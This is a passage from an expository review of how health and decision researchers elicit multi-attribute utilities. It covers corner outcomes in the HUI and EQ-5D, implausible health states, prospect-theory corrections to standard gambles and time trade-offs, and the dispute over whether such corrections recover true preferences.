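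Using the familiar outcome has other drawbacks. It doubles the number of global questions, since each constant now needs two utilities, and errors in both answers affect the difference. Each question's gamble is also still between the all-best and the all-worst flight. Such extreme outcomes are easy to believe when attributes go together, as mobility and mood do, but a traveller may well suspect a hidden problem with the cheapest flight if it is also the fastest and has the most legroom.

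Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, removed the extremes from the gamble as well. Their study was about how to get rid of an invasive crayfish in Sweden. They objected to the usual swing weights because these rely on unnatural outcomes, in which every attribute but one is at its worst. They asked an expert to choose two comfortable levels for each of four attributes: harm to other species, how long the harm lasts, feasibility and cost. The reference outcome had the better level of every attribute, and each of four other outcomes had the worse level of just one.

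The expert picked the outcome with lower feasibility as the worst of the four. Every gamble used it as the bad result and the reference outcome as the good one. The expert then compared each remaining outcome with these gambles, and could give a range instead of an exact probability. For instance, the expert judged the outcome with a higher cost to be as good as a gamble with a 90% to 96% chance of the reference outcome. The increase in cost was therefore only 4% to 10% as bad as the loss of feasibility. The expert never had to imagine a project that was terrible in every respect but one.

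Sahlin and colleagues found that the gambles were still conceptually challenging for someone without experience of such questions, and they recommend having a facilitator. Their evidence comes from a single expert, who was also one of the three authors. They asked only enough questions to calculate the weights, so they could not check whether the answers were consistent with one another.

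## Evidence on unlikely combinations in health and consumer studies

The Health Utilities Index (HUI) is a family of widely used health questionnaires whose weights come from corner outcomes. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada built the second version, HUI2, to follow children treated for cancer. The third version, HUI3, has eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. Each attribute has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible health states.

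*What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018) describes the HUI3 interviews with 504 residents of Hamilton, Ontario. Each person first rated 14 to 18 health states on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from least to most desirable, and then valued four to nine of these states with standard gambles. Success in a gamble meant perfect health, and failure meant either death or the state with the worst level on every attribute.

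Gambles played a smaller part in HUI2. Its designers fitted a curve that converts ratings into utilities, using only four states, which people had both rated and valued with gambles (McCabe, Stevens and colleagues, 2005, *Health State Values for the HUI 2 descriptive system*). Any bias in those few gambles therefore affects the whole set of HUI2 utilities.

### One bad attribute at a time

The usual corner outcome, with only one attribute at its best, would be very strange in HUI3. It might be someone with perfect eyesight who can't hear, speak, walk or use their hands, and who is in severe pain. HUI researchers use the opposite corners, where one attribute is at its worst and everything else is fine. A blind person in otherwise perfect health is much easier to picture. Cuervo, Castejón and colleagues (2014), in *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*, give this as the reason for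 writing the multiplicative form in terms of disutility, which is 1 minus utility:

disutility = (1/c) × {[1 + c × c₁ × d₁] × … × [1 + c × cₙ × dₙ] − 1}

Here d₁ runs from 0 at the best level of the first attribute to 1 at the worst, and c₁ is the disutility of the corner outcome in which only that attribute is at its worst. The constant c does the job that K did in the utility version, and the analyst finds it from the condition that the disutility is 1 when every attribute is at its worst:

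1 + c = (1 + c × c₁) × … × (1 + c × cₙ)

Suppose there are three attributes, and each corner outcome has a disutility of 0.50. These disutilities add up to 1.5, and c is −0.76. One severe problem then lowers utility by 0.50, a second by a further 0.31 and a third by a further 0.19. Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982), in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, interpret a negative c to mean that one problem is bad, but two or more are not that much worse. If the corner disutilities add up to less than 1, c is positive and each further problem lowers utility by more than the last.

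Loss aversion can reverse that conclusion. If the people in this example weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains and take the corner outcome as their reference point, they will ask for a 69% chance of full health instead of 50%. The analyst then records a disutility of 0.31 for each corner. The total falls to 0.92, so c becomes positive and the problems seem to make each other worse, even though they overlap.

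Kuspinar, Pickard and Mayo (2016), in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, followed the HUI3 procedure with 61 patients and five attributes, and the sign of c depended on whether they used standard gambles or ratings. Average utilities for the corner states were 0.80 to 0.91 from the gambles, but 0.39 to 0.65 from the ratings. With the gambles, the five corner disutilities are at most 0.20 each and total at most 1, so c is zero or positive. With the ratings, they are at least 0.35 each and total at least 1.75, so c is negative.

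Corner questions also assume everyone agrees which level of an attribute is worst. Torrance and colleagues dealt with this by choosing one good and one bad level of each attribute in advance, without telling respondents. If someone thought a different level was worst, the researchers corrected for it in the calculation.

### Levels that can't occur alone

Any corner question needs an attribute that can be at its worst while the others are at their best. More generally, the HUI designers wanted every combination of levels to be possible, a property they call structural independence. HUI2 doesn't meet this requirement. McCabe and colleagues point out that a person who can't control or use their arms and legs can't eat, bathe and dress normally.

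HUI3's designers chose attributes that can vary separately, and they dropped self-care. But when interviewers asked the Hamilton respondents what had mattered in their answers, 89% said the effect on their ability to look after themselves was quite or very important. They must have inferred that effect from what the cards said about sight, movement and thinking. So people add to a description even when nothing in it is contradictory.

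McCabe and colleagues used standard gambles to value HUI2 states in the UK. They kept the self-care attribute because they were revaluing an existing questionnaire, but they left out fertility, which reduced the number of states to 8,000. They chose 49 of these so that the levels of the six remaining attributes varied independently. When a state seemed implausible, they replaced it with a "back off" state, changing as few levels as possible to make it believable.

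Backing off a corner outcome makes the question easier to answer but the constant harder to calculate. Suppose the worst mobility is believable only when self-care is also at its worst. People give this combined state a disutility of 0.45, and the worst self-care alone a disutility of 0.20. If the attributes simply add up, mobility accounts for the remaining 0.25. If c is −0.8, its disutility m must satisfy:

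0.45 = m + 0.20 − 0.8 × m × 0.20

This gives m = 0.30. The same two answers are consistent with either constant, so the analyst needs other questions to learn about the interaction.

In the UK study, the preferred model subtracted less for the worst level of mobility, being unable to control one's arms or legs (0.113), than for a level meant to be milder, needing both equipment and another person's help to get around (0.131). The difference was not statistically significant, and respondents may have seen both levels as complete dependence. The estimate for the worst level was also weak because few of the valued states included it, perhaps partly because of the backing off.

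The model also predicted two of the 51 valued states badly. One combined running and jumping normally with needing equipment to eat, wash or dress, which respondents may have found hard to imagine. The other looked plausible, and McCabe and colleagues could not explain the error, so implausibility cannot account for both bad predictions.

In a broader test of the HUI3 formula, Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002) compared its utilities with directly measured ones for 73 states and found an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the formula for predicting people's answers in such interviews, but it can't rule out errors that affect both the corner outcomes and the test states.

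### How many states are worse than death?

*Incorporating Mortality in Health Utility Measures* (2020) reports that HUI3 rates 78% of its 972,000 health states as worse than death. This percentage gives each state equal weight, however few patients are in it. A state picked at random has problems with six or seven of the eight attributes on average, and few real people have so many.

The percentage depends on where death lies between the worst state and full health. The formula can't determine this, because death is not a combination of levels of vision, hearing and so on. Researchers have to ask about it separately and then rescale:

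utility = (s − z) / (1 − z)

Here s is the position of a state between the worst state (0) and full health (1), and z is the position of death on the same scale. The lowest possible HUI3 utility is −0.36, so death must lie about 26% of the way up this scale. A state 30% of the way up then has a utility of 0.05. If death were at 35% instead, the same state would have a utility of −0.08.

Designers of a questionnaire with many attributes can carry out this step in two ways, which nearly always give different results. *Incorporating Mortality in Health Utility Measures* says that designers had not noticed they were choosing between them. With the alternative, 85% of HUI3 states would be worse than death, about 68,000 more states than with the other method. The share is very high either way, but both figures depend on how people compared death with the state in which every attribute is at its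 worst level, which is probably the hardest state in the system to imagine.

When analysts average people's answers also affects the bottom of the scale. Suppose one person puts death halfway between the worst state and full health, and another considers the worst state exactly as bad as death. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for full health, their average position for death is 0.25, which gives the worst state a utility of −0.33 when death is reset to 0. If the analyst converts each person's answers before averaging, the worst state's utilities are −1 and 0, and their average is −0.50. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* discusses a related proposal to average people's answers between full health and the worst state first and bring in death separately.

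Researchers also limit how negative a utility can be. In the UK study of HUI2, people who considered a state worse than death compared immediate death with a gamble that gave full health with probability p and otherwise the bad state. Under expected utility, indifference means the state has a utility of −p/(1 − p). Someone who is indifferent at an 80% chance of full health gives the state a utility of −4. McCabe and colleagues recorded −p instead, in this case −0.8, so no recorded utility could fall below −1.

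In the original HUI2 survey, interviewers did not ask people to value states they considered worse than death, and the researchers excluded anyone who placed two or more states in that category. The lowest HUI2 utility is −0.03, but it might have been much lower if those people had been included.

### Combinations that people do report

Researchers have usually decided for themselves which states are implausible. The first large British survey to value the EQ-5D left out states that might have made the survey less credible to respondents. Bagust (2013), in *Improving valuation sampling of EQ-5D health states*, infers from the list of valued states that the researchers ruled out three pairs of levels: confinement to bed with normal self-care, confinement to bed with normal usual activities, and extreme self-care problems with normal usual activities. Bagust found no objective evidence to support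 this choice.

Marten, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), in *Implausible states*, checked such judgements against the health that people report. They used answers to the newer EQ-5D from 1,639,453 adults in a survey of patients registered with family doctors in England. This version has five levels for each of its five attributes, which gives 3,125 possible states. Respondents never reported 418 of these states, but they reported each of the 250 possible pairs of levels from two different attributes at least once. The rarest pair the paper mentions, severe problems with self-care but none with usual activities, occurred in 122 people.

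Some of those 122 may have ticked the wrong box, but that is a less likely explanation for the 24,173 people who reported severe problems with walking, or being unable to walk, but no problems with washing or dressing. This combination is unsurprising, since many wheelchair users wash and dress without help. An Australian study had excluded the equivalent combination from the older EQ-5D.

Marten and colleagues distinguish states that are rare from states that are difficult to imagine. Their survey measures only rarity, but difficulty of imagining a state matters more for the quality of people's answers. In *How Prevalent Are Implausible EQ-5D-5L Health States*, Yang, Feng and colleagues asked medical students to judge all 3,125 states. About 30% of the states, or roughly 940, seemed implausible to at least half of the students. Since only 418 states went unreported in England, at least 500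 of those the students doubted do occur.

Yang and colleagues also found that people had more difficulty with states they considered implausible and gave them lower values. People may have mentally worsened the good parts of these descriptions, though confusion could also have lowered the values. The students disagreed widely about which states were implausible, so no list of exclusions would leave only states that everyone finds plausible.

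### Does removing the odd states change the values?

Marten and colleagues then reanalysed an online survey in which 800 people in the UK chose between pairs of health states lasting different lengths of time. There were 120 pairs in all, and each person saw ten. The researchers removed every question that contained any of four suspect combinations of levels and calculated the values again. They did this with four different lists:

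| Source of the list | Combinations removed | Questions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first British survey | Normal usual activities with severe or extreme problems in mobility or self-care | 90 |
| The Australian study | Severe or extreme mobility problems with normal usual activities or normal self-care | 86 |
| The rarest pairs in the English survey | Moderate to extreme self-care problems with few or no problems in usual activities | 84 |
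| The commonest pairs among the unreported states | Normal usual activities with severe self-care problems, extreme pain, or severe or extreme anxiety | 90 |

Each list changed the values, but not in a consistent direction. Even the two lists based on the English survey had different effects. Usual activities was the most sensitive attribute, and the analyses differed on whether its worst level was worse than extreme anxiety or depression.

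For comparison, the researchers removed four randomly chosen combinations, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The averages were very close to the values from the full data, which suggests that the suspect combinations matter more than others. However, averages over 100 random removals would hardly differ from the full-data values even if each removal changed the results a lot. To tell whether removing the suspect combinations has an unusual effect, the researchers would have to compare it with the spread of results from the individual removals.

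The reanalysis also can't show how people would have answered if they had never seen the implausible states. McCabe and colleagues worried that seeing such a state might affect a person's answers to other questions in the same interview, and removing a question afterwards doesn't undo that. On the spread of answers, Marten and colleagues cite an experiment in which Polish students were less precise about states that combined very good and very bad levels.

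### Rewriting the description

Interviews give a better idea of how people handle a description they don't believe. Powell, Rowen and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing child and adolescent health*, held six focus groups with 30 adults in the UK. The participants first did time trade-offs for two states from the children's version of the EQ-5D, imagining themselves, another adult or a ten-year-old child in each state. One state had mainly physical problems and no worry, sadness or unhappiness. The other had pain and unhappiness but no problems with walking or self-care.

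Some participants rejected the first combination. One said that a person who can't do much is "gonna be a bit sad and unhappy somewhere surely". Others doubted that the pain in the second state was severe, reasoning that it can't be that bad if the person can still walk around.

Adding sadness to a physical disability makes the state worse than the one described, so its utility will be too low, while playing down the pain makes the utility too high. A researcher therefore can't correct for disbelief by moving all the utilities in one direction. The focus groups don't show how common either change is or how much it affects the utilities, and nobody in them answered a standard gamble.

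People also see connections between the parts of mental well-being. Yiu, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *A think-aloud study exploring the application of composite time trade-off*, asked 18 adults in Hong Kong to think aloud while they valued states from a scale with seven items, such as feeling relaxed and feeling close to other people. Eleven said that the level of one item affected how they would experience the others. Some states were hard to imagine, but Yiu and colleagues thought it was too early to exclude implausible ones.

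They also mention that, in an earlier British study, some people did not consider the highest level of every item the most desirable outcome. A corner question treats that state as the best possible, so it would use the wrong end point for these people even if they fully believed the description.

### More consistent answers to unrealistic options

Consumer researchers meet the same problem in conjoint analysis, which uses a statistical model to estimate how much each feature matters from people's judgments of whole products. These studies often include products that nobody sells, such as a cheap laptop with the fastest processor on the market. *Implausible alternatives in eliciting multi-attribute value functions* (Vetschera, Weitzl and Wolfsteiner, 2014) tested whether such products make people's answers worse.

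Participants judged shops that differed in distance, price, quality and size. One group saw only plausible combinations, while the other group's set included implausible ones. In both sets, some shops were at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one, so a consistent person should not prefer the worse shop. People disagree about whether larger shops are better, so the researchers accounted for each participant's preference about size.

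Participants who saw the implausible set preferred the worse shop in 9.0% of cases, compared with 17.9% in the plausible group, although Vetschera and colleagues had expected the implausible set to cause more mistakes. The implausible group's answers also fitted better with sensible preferences within each attribute, such as preferring lower prices. Both groups' answers reflected the stated importance of the attributes about equally well.

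One possible explanation is that unrealistic options are easier to compare. In real shops, a good feature usually comes with a bad one, so it takes some effort to notice that one shop is better overall. When a shop is close, cheap and good, the advantage is obvious. Odd combinations may also make people read more carefully.

Neither explanation implies that the answers were more accurate. A participant who always chooses the cheapest shop will make few mistakes of this kind, even if they care about quality when they actually shop. The same is true of gambles. In *Invariance and Inconsistency in Utility Ratings*, 400 people aged 65 or over valued needing help with activities such as bathing and dressing, alone and in combination. Seventy-six gave every state a utility of 1. Their answers were consistent, because they never valued a combination above one of its parts, but contain no information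 about which problems are worse.

The result is also less reassuring for scaling constants than for other parts of a utility function, because Vetschera and colleagues found no improvement in how people weighed one attribute against another. And constants can pass the usual check and still be wrong, as the example of mobility and mood showed.

### Drop, keep or soften

Dropping implausible states makes the levels of different attributes correlated, so it is harder to tell which attribute caused a change in utility. With two attributes, a correlation of r between their levels multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.3 raises the variance by 10%, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it 2.8 times as large, so a study would need 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision. Marten and colleagues kept all correlations below 0.3 in their reanalysis, but they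 started with far more questions than they needed. In a simulation by the Australian researchers, dropping 45 of the 243 states in the older EQ-5D made the design less efficient.

Bagust would choose states mainly by how often patients report them, so that fewer utilities depend on a model. He compared several countries' choices with surveys of 15,476 people in England and 43,144 hospital patients in the UK:

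| Countries | States valued directly | Share of the general population in those states | Share of hospital patients in those states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, Spain, US | 43 | 82% | 58% |
| Denmark | 47 | 88% | 75% |
| Germany | 36 | 82% | 57% |
| Japan, Netherlands | 18 | 74% | 44% |

In Japan and the Netherlands, more than half of such patients would get a utility that comes entirely from a model. But if a study included only common states, its values for the sickest patients would be entirely extrapolated. In the English survey, the 33 most common states covered 80% of people, and none included a severe or extreme problem. Bagust therefore recommends choosing common states within each level of overall severity.

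Keeping all the states preserves the design, but some people will value something other than the state on the card. Bagust argues that if respondents don't believe a state that patients do report, it has been described poorly. Marten and colleagues similarly suggest telling respondents that real people have reported every state in the survey. A sentence about a wheelchair user who washes and dresses without help might be enough to make that combination believable. This kind of explanation would not help with dying without bleeding, which is hard to value for a different reason.

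Using less extreme levels keeps the question believable, as with McCabe and colleagues' back-off states or the comfortable levels that Sahlin and colleagues let their expert choose. But the analyst must then work out the value of the full range from other answers. Suppose people value an improvement in mobility from halfway up the scale to the top at 0.20. If their answers to local questions give the halfway level a value of 0.5, the scaling constant for the full range is 0.20/0.5 = 0.40. If those answers wrongly give a value of 0.6, the analyst gets 0.20/0.4 = 0.50, so an error of 0.1 in the local value raises the scaling constant by 0.1.

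## Correcting the answers, and the dispute over doing so

If prospect theory describes how people answer questions about gambles, an analyst can use it to work back from a distorted answer to a utility. The alternative is to ask questions that give the same utility whether or not people distort probabilities. Researchers have mostly worked on correction, and in several studies it has made the results of different methods agree. But they disagree about which biases to correct, and some economists doubt that the corrected number measures the person's real preferences.

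### Keep the utilities, drop the biases

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed the best-known correction in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. The economist Robert Sugden, the main critic discussed below, describes the method in *Debiasing or regularisation* (2022). The analyst fits prospect theory to people's choices to estimate their utilities, loss aversion (λ) and probability weighting (γ), then keeps the utilities, sets λ and γ to 1, and works out which option has the highest expected utility.

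An analyst who can't measure a person's own λ and γ can use the 1992 estimates. If the sure outcome is the reference point, an answer of 50% in a standard gamble then becomes a utility of 0.29, and an answer of 70% becomes 0.42.

In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the gap between probability equivalence and certainty equivalence. Even so, Bleichrodt and colleagues considered it second best to having an interviewer go back over inconsistent answers with each person. They recommended corrected utilities for cases where this isn't possible.

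### Loss aversion, probability weighting or both?

In his study of 30 students and graduates, Oliver tried to identify which part of the correction produces its effect. The participants' chained utilities for years of life had often been higher than their direct ones. He recalculated all the utilities in five ways with the 1992 parameters, and each time repeated seven comparisons between direct and chained values.

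| Correction | Comparisons with a significant difference (out of 7) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3 |
| Probability weighting, without a reference point | 5 |
| Probability weighting, with the sure outcome as reference point | 5 |
| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 3 |
| Loss aversion, and weighting only for answers up to 10% or from 90% | 6 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 |

The answers became more consistent only when they were corrected for loss aversion and nothing else. This correction lowered the median utility of ten more years of life from 0.75 to 0.57, on a scale where 40 more years is 1. Oliver suggests that the 1992 weights, which came from gambles for money, may not suit years of life, or that probability weighting may not bias the standard gamble at all. Some comparisons, though, may have passed the consistency test only because a sample of 30 people was too small to detect the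 remaining difference.

Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, in *Health utility bias*, pooled 27 studies and found that correcting standard gambles for probability weighting helps a great deal, judged against rating scales. A person's rating of a health state depends on which other states are listed with it, so ratings may be too high in one study and too low in another. These errors should mostly cancel over many studies, whereas an error that always raises standard gamble utilities should remain.

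In the 16 studies with both ratings and standard gambles, the standard gamble utilities were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the ratings. Correcting for probability weighting reduced the gap to 0.09, and also correcting for loss aversion closed it. In 19 studies with time trade-offs, the uncorrected utilities were already about the same as the ratings. Doctor and colleagues took this as a sign that the biases in that method largely cancel out.

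The weak point is the use of ratings as the standard of comparison. Wakker and Deneffe object that a rating need not be a utility, because someone who follows expected utility perfectly could still rate outcomes on any scale that keeps them in the right order. Doctor and colleagues also accept that ratings might have a systematic bias that nobody has found yet.

They also had to correct each study's average answer, because they didn't have the individual answers. This can matter when people's answers differ a lot. If one person answers 50% and another 90%, their corrected utilities are 0.29 and 0.65, which average 0.47, whereas correcting their average answer of 70% gives 0.42.

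### Measuring each person's biases

Borrowed parameters don't account for differences between people, so Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of later years separately for each of 99 students in Rotterdam. Two refused to give up any years of life, which left 97. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states with both a standard gamble and a time trade-off.

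The median λ was 2, close to the usual estimate, but 13% of the students gave gains more weight than losses. The students distorted probabilities much less than the 1992 estimates imply, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses. The table shows the average utilities before and after the correction.

| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
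| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Most severe | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

After the correction, the two methods no longer differed significantly when the researchers joined their handful of measured points with straight lines. When they instead fitted standard curves to the same points, including Tversky and Kahneman's for the weights, a gap of about 0.1 remained for all three states.

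The methods agree on utilities so low that they are hard to believe. The Dutch public valued the mildest state, with slight problems in walking and usual activities, at 0.88. A utility of 0.49 for this state means that ten years in it are worth less than five healthy years. The students' uncorrected answers were already low, and the correction moved them further from the public's. Lipman and colleagues say the low values call for more research.

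The result also conflicts with the pooled studies, in which both the corrected standard gamble and the uncorrected time trade-off matched ratings. Among the students, the corrected standard gamble was far below the uncorrected time trade-off, and the two matched only when the time trade-off was corrected too. The correction made two methods agree in both cases, but the pooled studies imply that uncorrected time trade-offs are about right, while the student results imply that they are much too high.

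### Corrections in surveys of the public

Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, tried the approach on 150 members of the Dutch public. Researchers now use the composite time trade-off to value the EQ-5D. The method uses the ordinary time trade-off question for states better than death. For a state worse than death, the person compares a shorter healthy life with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. If the person finds those twenty years as good as four healthy years, the ten years in the state cancel out six healthy years, so the state's utility is −0.6.

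To correct that answer, the analyst needs to know the reference point. If the person compares everything with the full 20 years, loss aversion affects both parts of the trade equally, and the utility stays at −0.6. If the reference point is ten healthy years, the six years given up are a loss but the ten bad years are not. With λ at 2.25, the utility becomes −1.35.

The researchers had no evidence about which reference point people use here, so they calculated utilities under both. The choice hardly mattered for a fairly mild state, whose average utility fell from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.67. For the worst state on the EQ-5D, the average fell from −0.68 to −0.94 under the first assumption and to −3.41 under the second. At a utility of −3.41, one year in that state would cancel out more than three healthy years.

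Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues produced corrected values for every state on the older EQ-5D in *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff* (2024). They used interviews with 1,676 people in Spain, each of whom valued two of 18 states. They corrected for probability weighting and for people's tendency to give later years less weight, but not for loss aversion.

This choice reverses the direction of the correction. Suppose a person finds ten years with an illness as good as five healthy years, which gives an uncorrected utility of 0.5. The Spanish researchers valued T years of life at T^β, and the median respondent's β was about 0.58 for several of the states. With that exponent, the corrected utility is 0.5^0.58 = 0.67. Correcting the same answer for loss aversion instead, with λ at 2.25 and all years counting equally, gives 0.31.

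The survey also tested whether utilities carry over from riskless questions to risky ones. Each person answered an ordinary time trade-off and a risky version in which both options had a 50% chance of immediate death. The probability weights cancel, as they do in the Murcia experiment's lottery equivalent in years, so people should give the same answer to both versions.

Among people who considered the state better than death, the answers to the two versions differed significantly for 12 of the 18 states. With a second test, less sensitive to extreme answers, they differed significantly for eight. The "at least half" in the paper's summary therefore fits only the first test. The correction could not have closed these gaps, because it applies the same β to both answers.

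The differences also went in both directions. For a state with some problems washing and dressing, the average utility was 0.77 without risk and 0.85 with it. For a state in which a person can't wash, dress or carry out usual activities, it was 0.39 without risk and 0.30 with it. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may have raised the utilities from the ordinary time trade-offs. That could explain the second difference but not the first.

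### Questions in which the weights cancel

Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method does not require knowing how a person weights probabilities. One of their experiments was about investments in a country before an election. The amounts below are in thousands of German marks.

| Investment | If candidate 1 wins | If candidate 2 wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 80 | 100 |
| New | 10 | x₁ |

The person states the x₁ that makes the investments equally good. The analyst then replaces the 100 with x₁ and asks for a new amount, x₂, that makes them equally good again. Suppose the person gives the second candidate's victory a weight of w, whatever its probability. The first answer means:

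w × u(x₁) + (1 − w) × u(10) = w × u(100) + (1 − w) × u(80)

Rearranging gives:

w × [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − w) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The second answer gives the same equation with x₂ and x₁ on the left:

w × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and w cancels:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100)

The person has named two steps of equal utility, and the analyst doesn't need to know the weight or the probability. Loss aversion can also cancel out, because if the person sees 10 and 80 as losses and the larger amounts as gains, λ multiplies the right-hand side of both equations.

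Thirteen finance researchers gave average answers of 215, 345, 503 and 709. They therefore valued the step from 100 to 215 about as much as the step from 503 to 709, although the second is nearly twice as large.

In the other experiment, participants imagined having symptoms of one of two diseases and chose an operation without knowing which disease they had. They named lengths of life, starting from six years. The table compares the resulting utilities with answers to ordinary standard gambles about the same lengths of life. Six years has a utility of 0, and the longest life, 31.5 years on average, has a utility of 1. The last column corrects the average standard gamble answers using the 1992 parameters, with the sure outcome as the reference point.

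| Years of life (average) | Tradeoff method | Standard gamble | Standard gamble, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

If the tradeoff method gives the right utilities, the correction cuts the average error from 0.20 to 0.09. But it overcorrects for the two longer lives, perhaps because the 1992 parameters exaggerate how much these people distorted probabilities. This is a rough check, since only 20 people answered the standard gambles.

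To be immune to weighting, the method needs more questions and more complicated gambles. Each answer also goes into the next question, so mistakes can build up. Wakker and Deneffe could use the answers of only 41 of the 54 people in the experiment on length of life. Four of the others could not name a length of life that would make the operations equally good in the last question.

The method's most serious limitation for health research is that, as with certainty equivalence, the person has to answer with a quantity. It can therefore give a utility for 20 years of life but not directly for 20 years with arthritis. It can still help to correct other methods. Lipman and colleagues used it in their 2019 experiment to measure how much the students valued years gained and lost.

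### Is there a true preference to recover?

Sugden objects to the idea that a correction uncovers what people really want. He gives the example of someone who wins a competition and can choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. The winner may see both prizes as gains, or may feel that they already have €100 and are being asked to risk it. The gamble looks better when both prizes are seen as gains, but Sugden considers it a mistake to ask which view is correct. If the winner would gamble under one view and not the other, no further fact about them settles which choice shows what they really want.

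Expected utility theory can't settle the dispute either. Its axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, but many different sets of preferences meet that requirement. In the Murcia experiment, the median answers for 24 years in state A implied a utility of 0.68 with probability equivalence and 0.60 with certainty equivalence. A consistent person could have either utility, so the theory shows that the answers conflict but not which one to change.

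Prospect theory's success gives only limited support for correcting the answers. If correcting for loss aversion removes the gap between two methods, that is good evidence that loss aversion caused the gap, but it doesn't show that the corrected utility is the person's true one. Expected utility theory already allows for a dislike of risk through the curve of the utility function. Sugden sees no empirical reason to treat that dislike as part of the person's preferences but loss aversion as an error.

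Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker were more cautious than the word "correction" suggests. They attributed the inconsistencies to the measuring instruments rather than to irrational respondents, and Sugden quotes them as calling "the very existence of true underlying preferences" controversial.

Lipman and colleagues tested the objection in the 2022 study by explaining to respondents what the utilities are for, showing them the utility that each answer implied, and letting them raise or lower it. Depending on the state, 38% to 69% left it unchanged. Those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it, and most changes went in the direction that the correction predicted. But the changes were small. For the fairly mild state, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.76, while the corrections gave 0.70 or 0.67.

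This gives some support to the idea of a true preference, since people did not treat every answer as equally good once they saw what it meant. But people may have stayed close to the number on the screen just because it was there. They also no longer had to give up any years of life, so they may have been answering a different question. The researchers say it is debatable whether true utilities exist.

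The objection is weaker where people have misunderstood a fact. The people who added up the overlapping death rates for lung cancer treatments made a mistake by any standard, and would presumably want to correct it. Sugden accepts that beliefs can be wrong in this way. But the remedy is to explain the figures and ask them again, which doesn't require an estimate of λ.

### A decision needs some number

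The best reply is that public bodies can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter. NICE has to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and it needs a utility if it wants to take people's preferences into account. The uncorrected number is no more neutral than the corrected one, because reading an answer of 68% as a utility of 0.68 assumes that the person follows expected utility, and the evidence indicates that most people don't.

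Sugden largely accepts this reply, but he thinks it changes what the correction means. In what he calls regularisation, the public body turns inconsistent preferences into a consistent measure of welfare because it has to justify its decisions to everyone. A private person may be happy to take one choice at a time and not care whether the choices are consistent. Consistency is then a standard that officials set for themselves, and they need not claim to have found anyone's hidden preferences.

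On this view, some features of the 2001 method also make more sense. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker left out the part of the 1992 theory in which each further step away from the reference point counts a little less, because this made it easier to separate utility from loss aversion. Sugden finds that reason acceptable for someone who needs a usable number, but it would be a poor reason for someone trying to discover a true one.

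Officials' need for a number doesn't determine which number they should use, however. Sugden mentions a simpler alternative, fitting expected utility directly to all of a person's answers and accepting an imperfect fit. Like the correction, this starts from what people said and satisfies expected utility. For state A at 24 years, a compromise between the two Murcia answers would lie between 0.60 and 0.68, while correcting them with the 1992 parameters gives 0.40 and 0.46. The £15,000-a-year treatment in the earlier example would be too expensive for NICE at any utility from 0.60 to 0.68, but not at either of the corrected ones.

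Uncorrected utilities do also rest on a theory, but a wrong correction can make them less accurate than no correction. Suppose everyone in a group gives an illness a true utility of 0.70, takes probabilities at face value, and has a λ of 2.25. Those who take the illness as their reference point answer 84%, and the correction brings them back to 0.70. Those who take full health as their reference point correctly answer 70%, and the same correction lowers them to 0.51. The correction brings the group's average closer to the truth only if more than about 58% of people start from the illness. In van Osch and Stiggelbout's interviews, 52% of the classified remarks indicated that starting point. The share of people may differ from the share of remarks, but if the two were similar, the correction would have made the average slightly less accurate.

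Some evidence also suggests that people are less influenced by a reference point than the correction assumes. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that when a loss was only a matter of presentation, the vast majority of participants subtracted it from the money they had been given and judged what remained. If people treat standard gambles about health in the same way, correcting for loss aversion would adjust for a bias that most of them don't have. But a participant can easily subtract $10 from $30, while it is much less obvious how a patient would do the same with a risk of death.
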